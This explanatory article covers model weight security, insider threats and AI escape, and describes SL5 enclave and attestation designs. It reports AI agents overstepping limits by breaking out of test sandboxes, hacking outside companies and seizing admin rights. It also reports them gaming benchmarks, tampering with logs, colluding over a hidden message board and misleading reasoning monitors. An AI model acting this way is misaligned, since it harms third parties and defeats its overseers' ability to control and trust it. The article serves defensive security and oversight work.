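# Model weight security and internal access controls against AI escape and insider misuse

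## Model weights, internal access and the two threats

Model weight security is the branch of computer security that protects the files of a trained AI model from theft, tampering and unapproved use. Internal access controls are the rules and technical limits on what an AI developer's staff, and the AI systems working there, may do with those files and the models that run from them. Both matter most at frontier developers, the few companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) that build the most capable systems.

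AI developers have reason to guard their model weights against spies and criminals, but two other threats start inside the company. A model could copy itself out of its developer's control, or run on the developer's computers without anyone's approval. A few people with privileged access, possibly the company's leaders, could also use a frontier system to gain power over everyone else.

### Weights, inference and fine-tuning

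A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of mathematical operations whose results depend on a huge set of numbers called weights. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the network predicts its training data well. The developer then saves them as files. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a single commercial drive.

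Inference means running the finished model. The computer breaks the user's text into short pieces called tokens, turns them into numbers and passes these through the network. The network uses the text so far and the weights to compute a probability for every possible next token, written p(next token | text so far; θ), where θ stands for all the weights. The computer picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Inference doesn't change the weights, but they must be in the memory of the machines that do the computing, so a developer with a model in service cannot keep the weights only in offline storage.

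Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. The trainer measures the model's error L on the new examples and shifts the weights θ slightly in the direction that reduces it, with η setting the step size: θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ). This takes far less data and computing power than the original training. Developers use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone else who has the weights can use it to train the model to stop refusing.

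The weight files contain only one kind of safeguard, the model's trained behaviour, such as refusals. The developer's other safeguards run on its servers: filters on questions and answers, account checks, usage limits, logs, monitors and the ability to shut the model down. Someone who steals the weights avoids all of these and can remove the refusals by fine-tuning. For this reason, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) separates the theft of weights from sabotage and misuse, which happen on systems the developer still runs. After a theft, the developer has no control over the stolen copy, and nobody can recall it.

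The thief also avoids paying for training, the most expensive step. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) quotes an estimate of $40 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4, against a few cents for answering one query with it. But the thief still needs specialised chips to run a frontier model, and a great many of them to run thousands of copies.

### Models at work inside the company

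A company that trains a new model usually uses it internally before releasing it to customers. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) also includes models that are sold outside the company, and Delaney and colleagues include a public model if the company runs it internally with extra capabilities, broader access or weaker filters. The broader definitions suit security questions better, because a public model poses a different risk once an employee can turn off its filters.

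How long companies use a model internally before releasing it varies. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before release. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally from 24 February 2026. It announced the model on 7 April and then made it available only to a small set of cybersecurity partners. The known period for GPT-5 is three weeks, but that is counted from when the outside evaluator METR got access, and OpenAI may have started using the model earlier. Delaney and colleagues conclude that the internal-only period has been getting shorter. They also see an incentive to lengthen it, because a model that speeds up AI research will help competitors as soon as they can buy it.

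In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep research-capable models to themselves, and only a fifth expected public release. One participant predicted that companies would hold back the strongest model and sell cheaper ones trained to imitate it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that the public knows far less about internal deployment decisions than about external releases, so outsiders have little to check such forecasts against.

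Some internal versions are helpful-only models, which lack the training or filters that make a model turn down harmful requests. Developers keep them for testing, because they learn little about how much a model could help a bioweapons maker if it declines to answer. Anthropic ran a helpful-only snapshot of Mythos Preview in a trial of virology protocols, and used helpful-only variants to measure its raw ability at influence operations and at evading safeguards. Such a model would also be valuable to an employee with bad intentions. Models still in development raise a related problem, since they may not yet have completed their safety and alignment training, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* acknowledged in October 2026.

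Companies increasingly run these models as agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks. They write code, launch experiments and act on the results. In 2025 Stix and colleagues could only speculate that such agents might be allowed to read a company's code and research secrets, write the code that trains the next model, and merge that code without human involvement. A year later Delaney and colleagues wrote that internal models and the employees who use them often have access to training infrastructure, security controls and the weights themselves.

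OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a case involving a model built to work alone for long periods, which the company had let some staff use. In one task, staff told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on asked for a public submission. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions that blocked it from the outside site. After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused access, added a monitor that follows the whole task instead of judging single actions, and then restored limited use.

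Monitoring of this kind has also had gaps elsewhere. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites a METR assessment that found Anthropic's internal monitoring missed calls to subagents, the helpers an agent launches to do part of its work. OpenAI has since said that it monitors all internal use that involves tools (EconoTimes, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, November 2026).

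### Escape

Self-exfiltration means that an AI system copies its own weights to computers its developer does not control. The system would have to read the weight files, move terabytes of data past the network's defences and find enough computing power elsewhere to run on. If it succeeded, the result could be what *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls rogue replication, in which an agent copies itself, obtains computing power and evades shutdown, and the copies keep running after the original task has ended, with nobody able to switch them off.

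A model can also escape its developer's control while staying on the developer's own computers. In an unauthorised internal deployment, the model runs there without approval or outside the normal logging. Either a person or an AI can start one. Because the weights and chips are already inside the developer's network, nothing large has to cross the network boundary, and defences at that boundary have nothing to detect. The developer can still shut down any such deployment it finds.

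Stix and colleagues give a theoretical reason why a model might do any of this, called instrumental convergence. Almost any ambitious goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption, so a system trained to pursue difficult goals over months may come to seek computing power and resist shutdown, whatever its goal. The argument doesn't assume the model is malicious. It remains a hypothesis, and the best-documented incident so far had a more mundane cause.

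In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI models escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release and was running under reduced safeguards. The agents were trying to cheat by finding the answers to test problems, some of which may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Along the way, the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) mentions break-ins at four other services, which OpenAI did not name.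 *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that Anthropic's models had also escaped internal tests and hacked companies.

The agents were cheating on a test, so the incident is poor evidence that models want to escape, though much better evidence about their ability and opportunity to do so. Delaney and colleagues divide the risk into means, motive and opportunity. The agents had the means to defeat a containment system that OpenAI had tested, and they had an opportunity because the company's monitors of model reasoning did not cover these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

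In a follow-up experiment, OpenAI measured how readily a model compromises infrastructure during such tests. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions of the ChatGPT product. A stolen copy of the weights would not include that software or those instructions.

### Power grab

A power grab here means a small group illegitimately seizing control of a state or society with the help of AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how this might happen. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. The paper starts from the fact that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can stall and workers can strike. If AI systems surpass the best human experts and take over this work, a would-be ruler needs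 fewer people to cooperate. The paper identifies three risk factors.

Singular loyalty is the danger that an AI workforce will openly obey one leader or a small group. In one scenario, a military under pressure from a rival buys robot soldiers trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. Some of the robots' obedience to illegal orders would then result from haste rather than a plot.

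A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to serve one person or group that has been trained into a model. A chief executive who had replaced staff with obedient AI systems could order those systems to build such a loyalty into the next generation of models. That generation would pass it on to its successors, perhaps until the armed forces were using loyal systems. Researchers have already built test models, known as sleeper agents, that conceal a goal until they can act on it.

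Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most capable AI systems. The three authors estimate that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system as efficient as the human brain. Whoever controlled them would command more skilled labour for strategy, propaganda, hacking and weapons design than any state has now. Internal deployment is the natural route to exclusive access. Stix and colleagues describe levels of access that narrow from the whole company to selected teams, to the leadership and, at the extreme, to the chief executive alone. Leaders could also ask for exclusive access on security grounds, which makes the problem awkward for anyone designing security measures. Forethought proposes sharing capabilities with several independent parties. Exclusive access also worsens the other dangers, since a leader could use the best systems to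 plan where to place loyal AI or to hide a secret loyalty from auditors.

The whole argument assumes AI much more capable than the systems of April 2025, and singular and secret loyalties are harmful only where armies or governments rely on AI. Several companies of similar strength would make a coup less likely, though according to the paper a serious risk would remain. The paper also acknowledges that a powerful leader might remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power. Worries about escape are now supported by real break-outs, whereas worries about coups still rest mostly on reasoning about what future systems would make possible. The same controls also apply to more ordinary insider threats, such as employees and contractors who might misuse their authorised access because of a grievance, a cause or a foreign paymaster. An AI agent with such access belongs in the same category.

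### Confidentiality, integrity and authorised use

Delaney and colleagues write that insiders may "misuse, exfiltrate, or maliciously modify" a company's internal models. Each act breaks a different property that a developer would want to preserve. Exfiltration breaks confidentiality, which means that the weights do not leak. Malicious modification breaks integrity, which means that nobody alters the weights unnoticed. Misuse breaks authorised use, which means that the weights run only for approved purposes. Escape and power grabs can each break all three.

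| Property | Escape | Power grab |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | A model copies its weights to outside computers | A faction takes a copy to run in private |
| Integrity | A model tampers with the training of its successor | Insiders train a secret loyalty into the next model |
| Authorised use | A model starts unlogged copies of itself on the company's cluster | Leaders use a helpful-only model to plan a takeover |

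Integrity has to cover more than the weight files. Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that internal users can sometimes change a model's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every request. An employee with that access could instruct the model to put the employee's own interests first without changing the weights. A mild version of this may already have happened. Stix and colleagues cite a report, apparently confirmed by an engineer at the AI company xAI, that the system prompt of its Grok 3 model once told it to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

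A measure can also protect the confidentiality of model weights very well and do nothing to prevent misuse by authorised users. Suppose a developer keeps a two-terabyte model on a sealed group of machines and lets only one gigabyte of data leave them per day. A thief would need 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, to get the whole file out. Now suppose an executive with a valid login asks a helpful-only version on those machines for a plan to sideline the country's parliament. A fifty-page plan is perhaps 150 kilobytes of text, less than a five-thousandth of the daily limit, so the limit would not stop the executive from getting it, even though it still protects the weights.

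The available measures fall into three groups. The first protects the weight files and the machines that hold them. The second limits what people and models can do with a running system, under the principle of least privilege, which gives each only the permissions that the current task needs. The third is multi-party authorization, a technical control that blocks actions such as copying the weights or changing a model's training until two or more authorised parties approve them. Forethought adds that security against secret loyalties and unauthorised access to models without guardrails should hold even against senior executives, who can ordinarily order a control switched off.

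## Who counts as an insider: AI models, employees and executives

In security work, an insider is someone who already has authorised access to what is being protected. In 2012 the US National Insider Threat Task Force described insider threat as the danger that such a person will use that access to harm national security, "wittingly or unwittingly". This definition covers careless employees as well as spies. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reduces the official definitions to two elements. An insider has authorised access to information, equipment, networks or people, and takes actions that can do damage, intentionally or not.

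An AI developer can apply the same two elements to its weights, its training code and the machines that run them. An insider is then anyone or anything that has authorised access to these and could use it to do harm, including employees, contractors, executives and AI agents. Calling someone an insider doesn't imply wrongdoing, since nearly all insiders use their access properly. An outside hacker isn't an insider, but may take over an insider's account or recruit its owner.

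### The argument for counting models

Three of the four people who wrote the memo work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The four wrote it in June 2026 about models inside US government agencies and contractors. They claim that a misaligned model, one whose goals differ from what its developers or users intended, poses an insider risk "functionally indistinguishable" from that of a human.

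The argument for counting AI models as insiders starts from the access they are given. Models now run on the classified networks of the US Department of War. The department's AI platform, GenAI.mil, has more than 1.3 million users, and staff can build agents on it that work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. AI companies give their own models similar access. In May 2026, two months before the break-out at OpenAI, agents in the company's research environment began leaving one another messages on an internal server that supplied software packages. They didn't have to break in, because the company had issued them shared credentials for the server, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The agents later exploited flaws to gain administrator rights that nobody had granted them, after which they behaved more like intruders.

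The argument also depends on models being able to do damage with their access. In research settings, models have blackmailed developers, sabotaged tasks, tried to copy out their own weights, secretly opened restricted tools and lied about their actions. Pistillo and colleagues add whistleblowing, which a government could treat as a leak, and accidental exposure of secret material. They accept that a model that misbehaves in a test designed to provoke misbehaviour won't necessarily do the same in real use. Their evidence is mostly about what models can do, with a few examples of odd behaviour outside tests.

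Models with the necessary access and ability can leak, sabotage and steal, as people can. But a company designing access controls also needs to know whether a model is as likely as a person to cause harm and whether the same checks would catch both, and neither follows from their being able to do the same kinds of harm. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that models may be the greater danger, because agencies already vet and monitor their staff but have no such programme for models. Most of the American rules they cite refer to "a person" or to "personnel", though the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already lists models among insider threats.

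Their recommendations also differ for AI models and people. They want agencies to test each model in hostile simulated situations, monitor it continuously, and add controls that still work if the testing and monitoring miss something. Agencies already record what users do on classified networks, but no employer could test a job applicant the same way, with thousands of staged temptations and a comparison of the results.

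### What models have done with their access

Incidents made public in July 2026 supplied some of the real-world evidence that the memo lacked. After OpenAI disclosed its break-out, Anthropic searched the records of about 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the three incidents it found, and Anthropic reported a fourth in September. In all four, the company had given a Claude model a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden text. According to the instructions, the model was in a simulation without internet access. A partner company had built the exercises, and an error in the set-up left the internet connection open.

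Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it recognised the target was real. In the fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

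Anthropic found no attempt by any of these models to copy itself out, hide its actions or pursue a goal beyond the exercise. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. It revised that view in September, after its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with added evidence that the systems were real. The model stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the fault as a mixture of recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

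These are serious failures, but they are poor examples of insider harm because the tests ran on machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems, and the victims had never given Claude any permissions. The nearest human equivalent is a hired security tester who breaks into the wrong building. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case that fits the definition better. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and used it to take a series of unauthorised actions.

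The OpenAI agents come closest to the insider described in the memo, because they harmed the company that had given them access. They overloaded the package server until it failed. They also took over a research cluster and then obtained credentials for other internal systems, including one that stored secrets. OpenAI has not reported that they copied any weights.

### Where the comparison with people fails

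A single model can act as thousands of insiders at once. METR and Redwood Research, a group that works on controlling untrusted AI, found that about 1,200 agents in separate environments at OpenAI used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

Having many copies of a model matters most when a safeguard relies on one insider checking another. Suppose two people each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of approving something disastrous. If their errors are independent, both will approve it with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Two copies of a model have the same weights and may make the same mistakes. In the worst case, whatever misleads one always misleads the other, and the probability that both will approve it is one in a thousand.

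However, copies of a model don't always act alike. Some of OpenAI's agents read the message board, called the activity unethical and refused to join in. When Anthropic replayed the run in which its research model had stopped attacking, the model kept attacking in most of the replays. One copy's good behaviour is therefore limited evidence of how the others will behave. Copies can also influence one another. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

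Removing a model is also harder than dismissing an employee. OpenAI believed it had shut down all work with the responsible family of models by 23 July, but on 29 July it shut down another saved version, which had been running with little traffic.

By Greenblatt's account, the agents needed less than four hours to develop a way of cheating that worked across the whole test. They got from OpenAI's test environment into Hugging Face's production systems within a few days, and the alert that led OpenAI to discover the intrusion came about a week later. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

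In principle, models are much easier to watch than people. A developer can record every instruction a model receives, every action it takes and, with many current models, the reasoning it writes down. Employers have no such record of their employees' thoughts. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts, using software to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review.

But somebody has to search the right records and understand them. Anthropic's first search missed a set of runs with internet access, so the January incident stayed hidden until August. At OpenAI, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to agents using the package server to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Some of the agents also tried to tamper with logs, though their aim was to fool the program that scored the test.

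A model's written reasoning can mislead a monitor too. When Anthropic tested its reasoning monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, they missed the behaviour because the model's insistence that everything was simulated misled them. Other monitors, which check actions as they happen and can block them, caught it reliably.

A model also cannot carry a drive out of the building. It has to find a person to help or send its weights over a network, where a limit on outgoing data may stop it. This is a defender's clearest advantage over a model, and it doesn't apply to employees.

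People have weaknesses and restraints that models lack. An employer can check a person's past before hiring, and the threat of prison deters some would-be thieves. But a foreign intelligence service can bribe an employee or threaten the employee's family. Bribes and the threat of prison have no obvious effect on a model, although the six-minute deadline shows that a message can manipulate one. People can also have the legal authority to give orders, dismiss staff and rewrite company policy, which no model has, although a model can work for someone who does.

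### What human insiders have done

The obvious crime for a human insider at an AI company is stealing the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says there was no confirmed and publicly documented case of this, by insiders or anyone else, as of December 2025. This is weak evidence that the weights are safe, because copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice the theft, and a company that does notice may not disclose it. The report also warns that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

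Rivals can also copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six China-based companies of extracting capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models this way. Distillation requires neither the weight files nor an insider, so the accusation is not evidence of weak internal controls.

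The best-documented human insider in the AI industry is Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. Meanwhile, Ding was in talks to join one Chinese technology company and founding another. Ding downloaded the files to a personal computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning.

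The stolen pages described Google's AI chips, the systems built around them and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The Justice Department did not mention model weights. The case shows that an employee with ordinary access could remove valuable secrets for most of a year, but not that the same employee could have removed a frontier model. As plain text, 2,000 pages come to about six megabytes, which would go unnoticed under a limit of one gigabyte a day, but a two-terabyte model would exceed that limit.

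Insiders can also change a model's behaviour without stealing anything. xAI has twice blamed its Grok chatbot's behaviour on unauthorised changes to the chatbot's standing instructions. In February 2025 an xAI engineer said an employee had added an instruction shielding Musk and Trump without asking anyone. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on X, and xAI said somebody had bypassed its review process and altered the instructions.

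Both cases suggest that one person with the right access can change what a widely used chatbot tells the public. But "unauthorised" is xAI's own description. The company did not name the person responsible for the May change, and outsiders have no way to tell whether an employee acted alone or on instructions.

### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues propose that a developer assess the danger from both kinds of insider by building a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that its internal use of a model is acceptably safe. The case has to cover the means, motive and opportunity of both models and people. Means is the ability to cause the harm covertly, motive is the inclination to do so, and opportunity is whether the company's permissions and monitoring would give them the chance.

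The developer has to answer separately for models and for people, and the evidence differs a good deal.

| | Evidence about models | Evidence about people |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Scores on tests of general ability, hacking and AI research; ability to hide reasoning or recognise a test | How much internal models add to what public models offer a weapons maker or hacker; whether they refuse harmful requests from staff |
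| Motive | Staged chances to misbehave; records of cheating and other incidents; analysis of the model's internal workings | Background checks; security violations; numbers of staff flagged as a concern |
| Opportunity | Permissions; how much of its code goes into use without human review; trials with models trained to misbehave | Numbers of staff at each level of access, including access to helpful-only models; logging; approval rules |

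The entries for models and people differ most on means. The developer measures a model's own skill, but for a person it measures the tools available to them, because an employee of modest ability can do far more damage with a powerful model that doesn't refuse. This covers a danger that the two halves of the safety case might otherwise miss. A model with no bad motives of its own and an employee with no special skills may each look safe, but together they have both the means and the motive.

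Delaney and colleagues expect arguments that a model lacks the means to fail soonest, because models keep improving. Arguments about opportunity are good only if the developer keeps testing its own controls by attacking them. They think evidence about motive will matter most in the long run, since a very capable model with wide permissions will have both the means and the opportunity.

Evidence about AI models' motives is weak. Anthropic's pre-release checks found no sign of misbehaviour as severe as that of Mythos 5. In a later simulation of that incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models misbehaved about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models misbehaved only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so nobody knows how they would act in a real one.

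Evidence about human motives is no better. Delaney and colleagues concede that even excellent vetting will miss some people, especially foreign agents. They cite Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company said its security standard was not meant to stop sophisticated insiders.

A developer has to show only that internal use adds little to the risk from AI systems that anyone can already use. The public would see only half of the result, because Delaney and colleagues recommend sending the part about human insiders to regulators in confidence. A published list of controls would help a malicious employee plan around them.

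They describe human insiders as "employees or contractors with privileged access" and have no separate category for executives. Most of their evidence about people comes from processes that executives control. Executives decide whom the company vets, who reviews a flagged employee and which logs the company keeps.

### Five test cases

Pistillo and colleagues had in mind a model that copies its weights to outside computers on its own initiative. The definition fits this case well because the model had authorised access and did harm with it, and no human intended the result. Background checks on staff don't help here, so the developer has to rely on what it knows of the model's motives and on controls that limit its opportunity. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, has pointed out that as security improves, only the more capable models will get past it, so escapes should become rarer but each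 one more dangerous.

An employee could also tell the model to copy itself out. Leike has noted that self-exfiltration can result from misuse as well as from misalignment, and the two would look much the same on the network. In the misuse case, the model may simply be following instructions, so evidence that it has no hidden goals would not rule out the threat. The employee may not need permission to read the weights if the agent has it and acts on the employee's instructions. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad rights uses them on behalf of someone who lacks them. Training the model to refuse such requests would make this harder, but a helpful-only model lacks that training. Narrowing the agent's permissions would help in both this case and the previous one.

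An employee who copies the weights without involving a model is the traditional insider, and the type most like Ding. Alignment training and monitors that read a model's reasoning don't help against this kind of theft. The employee can bypass the network by carrying out a drive, so searches at the door and limits on who can touch the machines matter more. Vetting and the threat of prosecution work as they do in any other industry. Ding faced a maximum of 15 years in prison for each count of espionage.

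A model with a secret loyalty involves two insiders. One is the person who used their access to the training process to plant the loyalty, perhaps years ago, and the other is the model, which has access now. Even if the company dismisses that person and cancels every password, the model will still serve them. Tests that tempt the model to misbehave may reveal nothing if it acts only on a signal that the testers don't know. The definition of an insider still covers both, but a company that checks only who has access today will miss the person who planted the loyalty. The best way to find that person is through records of who changed the training data and code, which may look like routine bookkeeping.

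Defining an insider threat as misuse of authorised access fails for executives, because it assumes that somebody else has set the limits of what is authorised. Suppose a chief executive orders staff to run a helpful-only model for the leadership and to keep no logs. The executive is exceeding limits that he or she also sets, so on paper nothing unauthorised has happened. Even the phrase "outside the normal logging" gives little protection, because the executive can decide what normal logging is.

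Treating the model as an insider doesn't solve this either. Pistillo and colleagues define misalignment as a departure from what the developers or users intended, but a model that helps the executive plan a takeover is doing what its user intends. It would pass a test for misaligned goals, while the company's insider-risk programme could instead flag an employee who objected.

The definition can cover executives only if "authorised" means more than approved by whoever is in charge. The authority has to come from a rule that the executive cannot change alone, such as a law, a decision of an independent board or a technical control that needs someone else's consent. The company needs such a rule to classify the secret order as a violation, which a log can then record and an auditor can find.

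## Protecting the weights: enclaves, outbound limits and encrypted computation

A rule that binds executives is of little use if somebody can copy the weights and run them where the rule doesn't apply. Most work on preventing such copying uses the vocabulary of *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organisation, for frontier developers' security teams and policymakers.

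### RAND's security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies, six government security specialists and two specialists in insider threats. It used the interviews and published accounts of past attacks to list 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to get at a model's weights. RAND included a method if it found evidence that someone had used it in a real attack, or if enough of the experts vouched that it was in use or soon would be. The experts then estimated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, and RAND took a rough average of their answers.

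The five security levels correspond to these five classes. A developer at a given level can probably stop the following attackers:

- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professionals who make a moderate effort or attack whatever is easiest
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders
- SL4: the ordinary operations of the world's leading hacking organisations, most of which belong to states
- SL5: the top-priority operations of the most capable of those organisations

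RAND makes a weaker claim for SL5 than for the other levels, saying only that such a system could plausibly stop attackers at that level. The levels classify attackers by their resources, not their position. An employee who acts alone in stealing weights falls under SL3, but the same employee working for a foreign intelligence service could be part of an SL5 operation.

RAND focused on weights partly because they are easier to protect than a company's other secrets. An engineer can memorise a model's architecture, and many engineers need to know it. Few employees need to read the full weights, so the developer can put them behind an interface that returns answers but doesn't allow copying. RAND left tampering with weights and misuse of legitimate interfaces outside its scope, so its security levels measure only confidentiality.

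RAND also counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which somebody irreversibly leaked one of the most capable models of its time, citing news reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Both companies had already given copies to outsiders, so these leaks don't contradict the lack of any confirmed theft from a developer's own systems.

Companies do not publish their security levels. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some well behind. This was a personal estimate from May 2025, and the companies have had a year and a half to improve since.

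### The design for Security Level 5

Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its work covers cyber, physical, insider and supply-chain security, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. In March 2026 the group published version 0.1, the first draft, of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips.

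Thiergart and colleagues consider an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, up to $1 billion and several years to spend on one operation, and a defender that is a company close to automating its own AI research. Such a company would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling it, which affects how much isolation it can accept.

The design has an outer and an inner zone. The outer zone, called the SL5 network, is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can link several sites, including the offices where researchers work. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one device doesn't expose the data. Material from outside, such as training data, first goes to a separate staging area, where the developer screens it for content that could poison a model's training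 or manipulate a running model. Thiergart and colleagues concede that no existing screening is good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

An air gap would have removed the route that OpenAI's agents took to Hugging Face in July 2026, but it would also cut off customers. RAND had assumed that a frontier model must be available online, and Thiergart asked in 2025 whether a company could continue inference at all at SL5. An air gap suits a model that the company keeps to itself, so a company that air-gaps its best model also moves closer to having exclusive access to it.

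The inner zone consists of weight enclaves, which hold the protected weights. Each enclave is in a single building, and no network cable directly connects two enclaves. All work that needs direct access to the weights happens inside an enclave, including training, inference, fine-tuning and research on the model's internal workings.

An enclave runs only code that the developer has tested and signed. To sign a program, the developer uses a secret key to compute a number from the program's contents. The machine checks this number with a matching public key and will not run the program if even one character has changed. Researchers normally write and run code interactively, one line at a time. Thiergart and colleagues prohibit this inside enclaves because a person who can run any command there can also copy the weights.

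Suppose an AI agent proposes an experiment and writes the code for it. The model itself runs in the enclave, but the experiment runs on a confined machine in the outer zone. If the agent took over that machine, it would still have no access to its own weight files. In this design, the OpenAI agents that gained administrator rights on a research cluster in July would have found no protected weights there.

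This protection depends on the quality of the review before signing, because an enclave will run any program with a valid signature, even a harmful one. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Security Priorities* that human review becomes a bottleneck as AI agents write more software at greater speed. An agent that cannot run its own code in the enclave might still get a flaw into signed code if a tired reviewer misses it.

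Most of the physical requirements come from the rules for rooms where American intelligence agencies handle secret material. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors that let in one person at a time, and two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is inside. Staff may not bring in wireless devices. Metal shielding around the enclave's computer racks must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold reduction in power. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether every rack needs that much shielding.

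Spies can reconstruct data from the faint radio signals that electronics emit, which is the traditional reason for shielding. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced model might learn to vary those signals on purpose to communicate. This is one of the few places where they consider a model as the attacker. They call misaligned models a distinct form of insider threat, but the draft contains no measures specifically for them because, in their view, defences against states already provide much of the same protection. That is reasonable for theft of the weights, but less so for a model that sabotages research it has permission to do. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart argued that no system could contain a superintelligent AI indefinitely, and that containment could only provide time to find better solutions.

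### Encrypted computation and attestation

Encryption protects files on a disk or in transit. But a computer normally has to decrypt data before computing with it, and anyone who controls the machine can then read the data. Confidential computing closes most of this gap by running the computation in a protected part of a processor that the rest of the machine cannot read.

The processors that matter most here are AI accelerators, the specialised chips that run the model. Each sits in a host, an ordinary computer that feeds it work. In the SL5 design the accelerator doesn't trust its host, and they cooperate in the following steps:

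1. During manufacture, the chip maker builds a secret identity key into the accelerator, where the host cannot read it.
2. When the accelerator starts, it measures the firmware it is loading, which means that it computes a short fingerprint of that software.
3. The accelerator signs the measurements with a key that its hardware protects. The signed report is the attestation.
4. A separate computer, which holds the key to the encrypted weights, checks the signature and compares the measurements with a list of approved software.
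5. If they match, that computer sends the key in a form that only this accelerator can use.
6. The accelerator shuts the host out of the relevant memory, decrypts the weights, does the calculation and encrypts the result before it lets the host back in.

Accelerators also encrypt the data they send to one another, because a frontier model is too large for one chip and its data constantly crosses the cables between chips. All of this depends on digital signatures and key exchange. The weaknesses in deployed cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 may affect them, though the companies named no algorithms.

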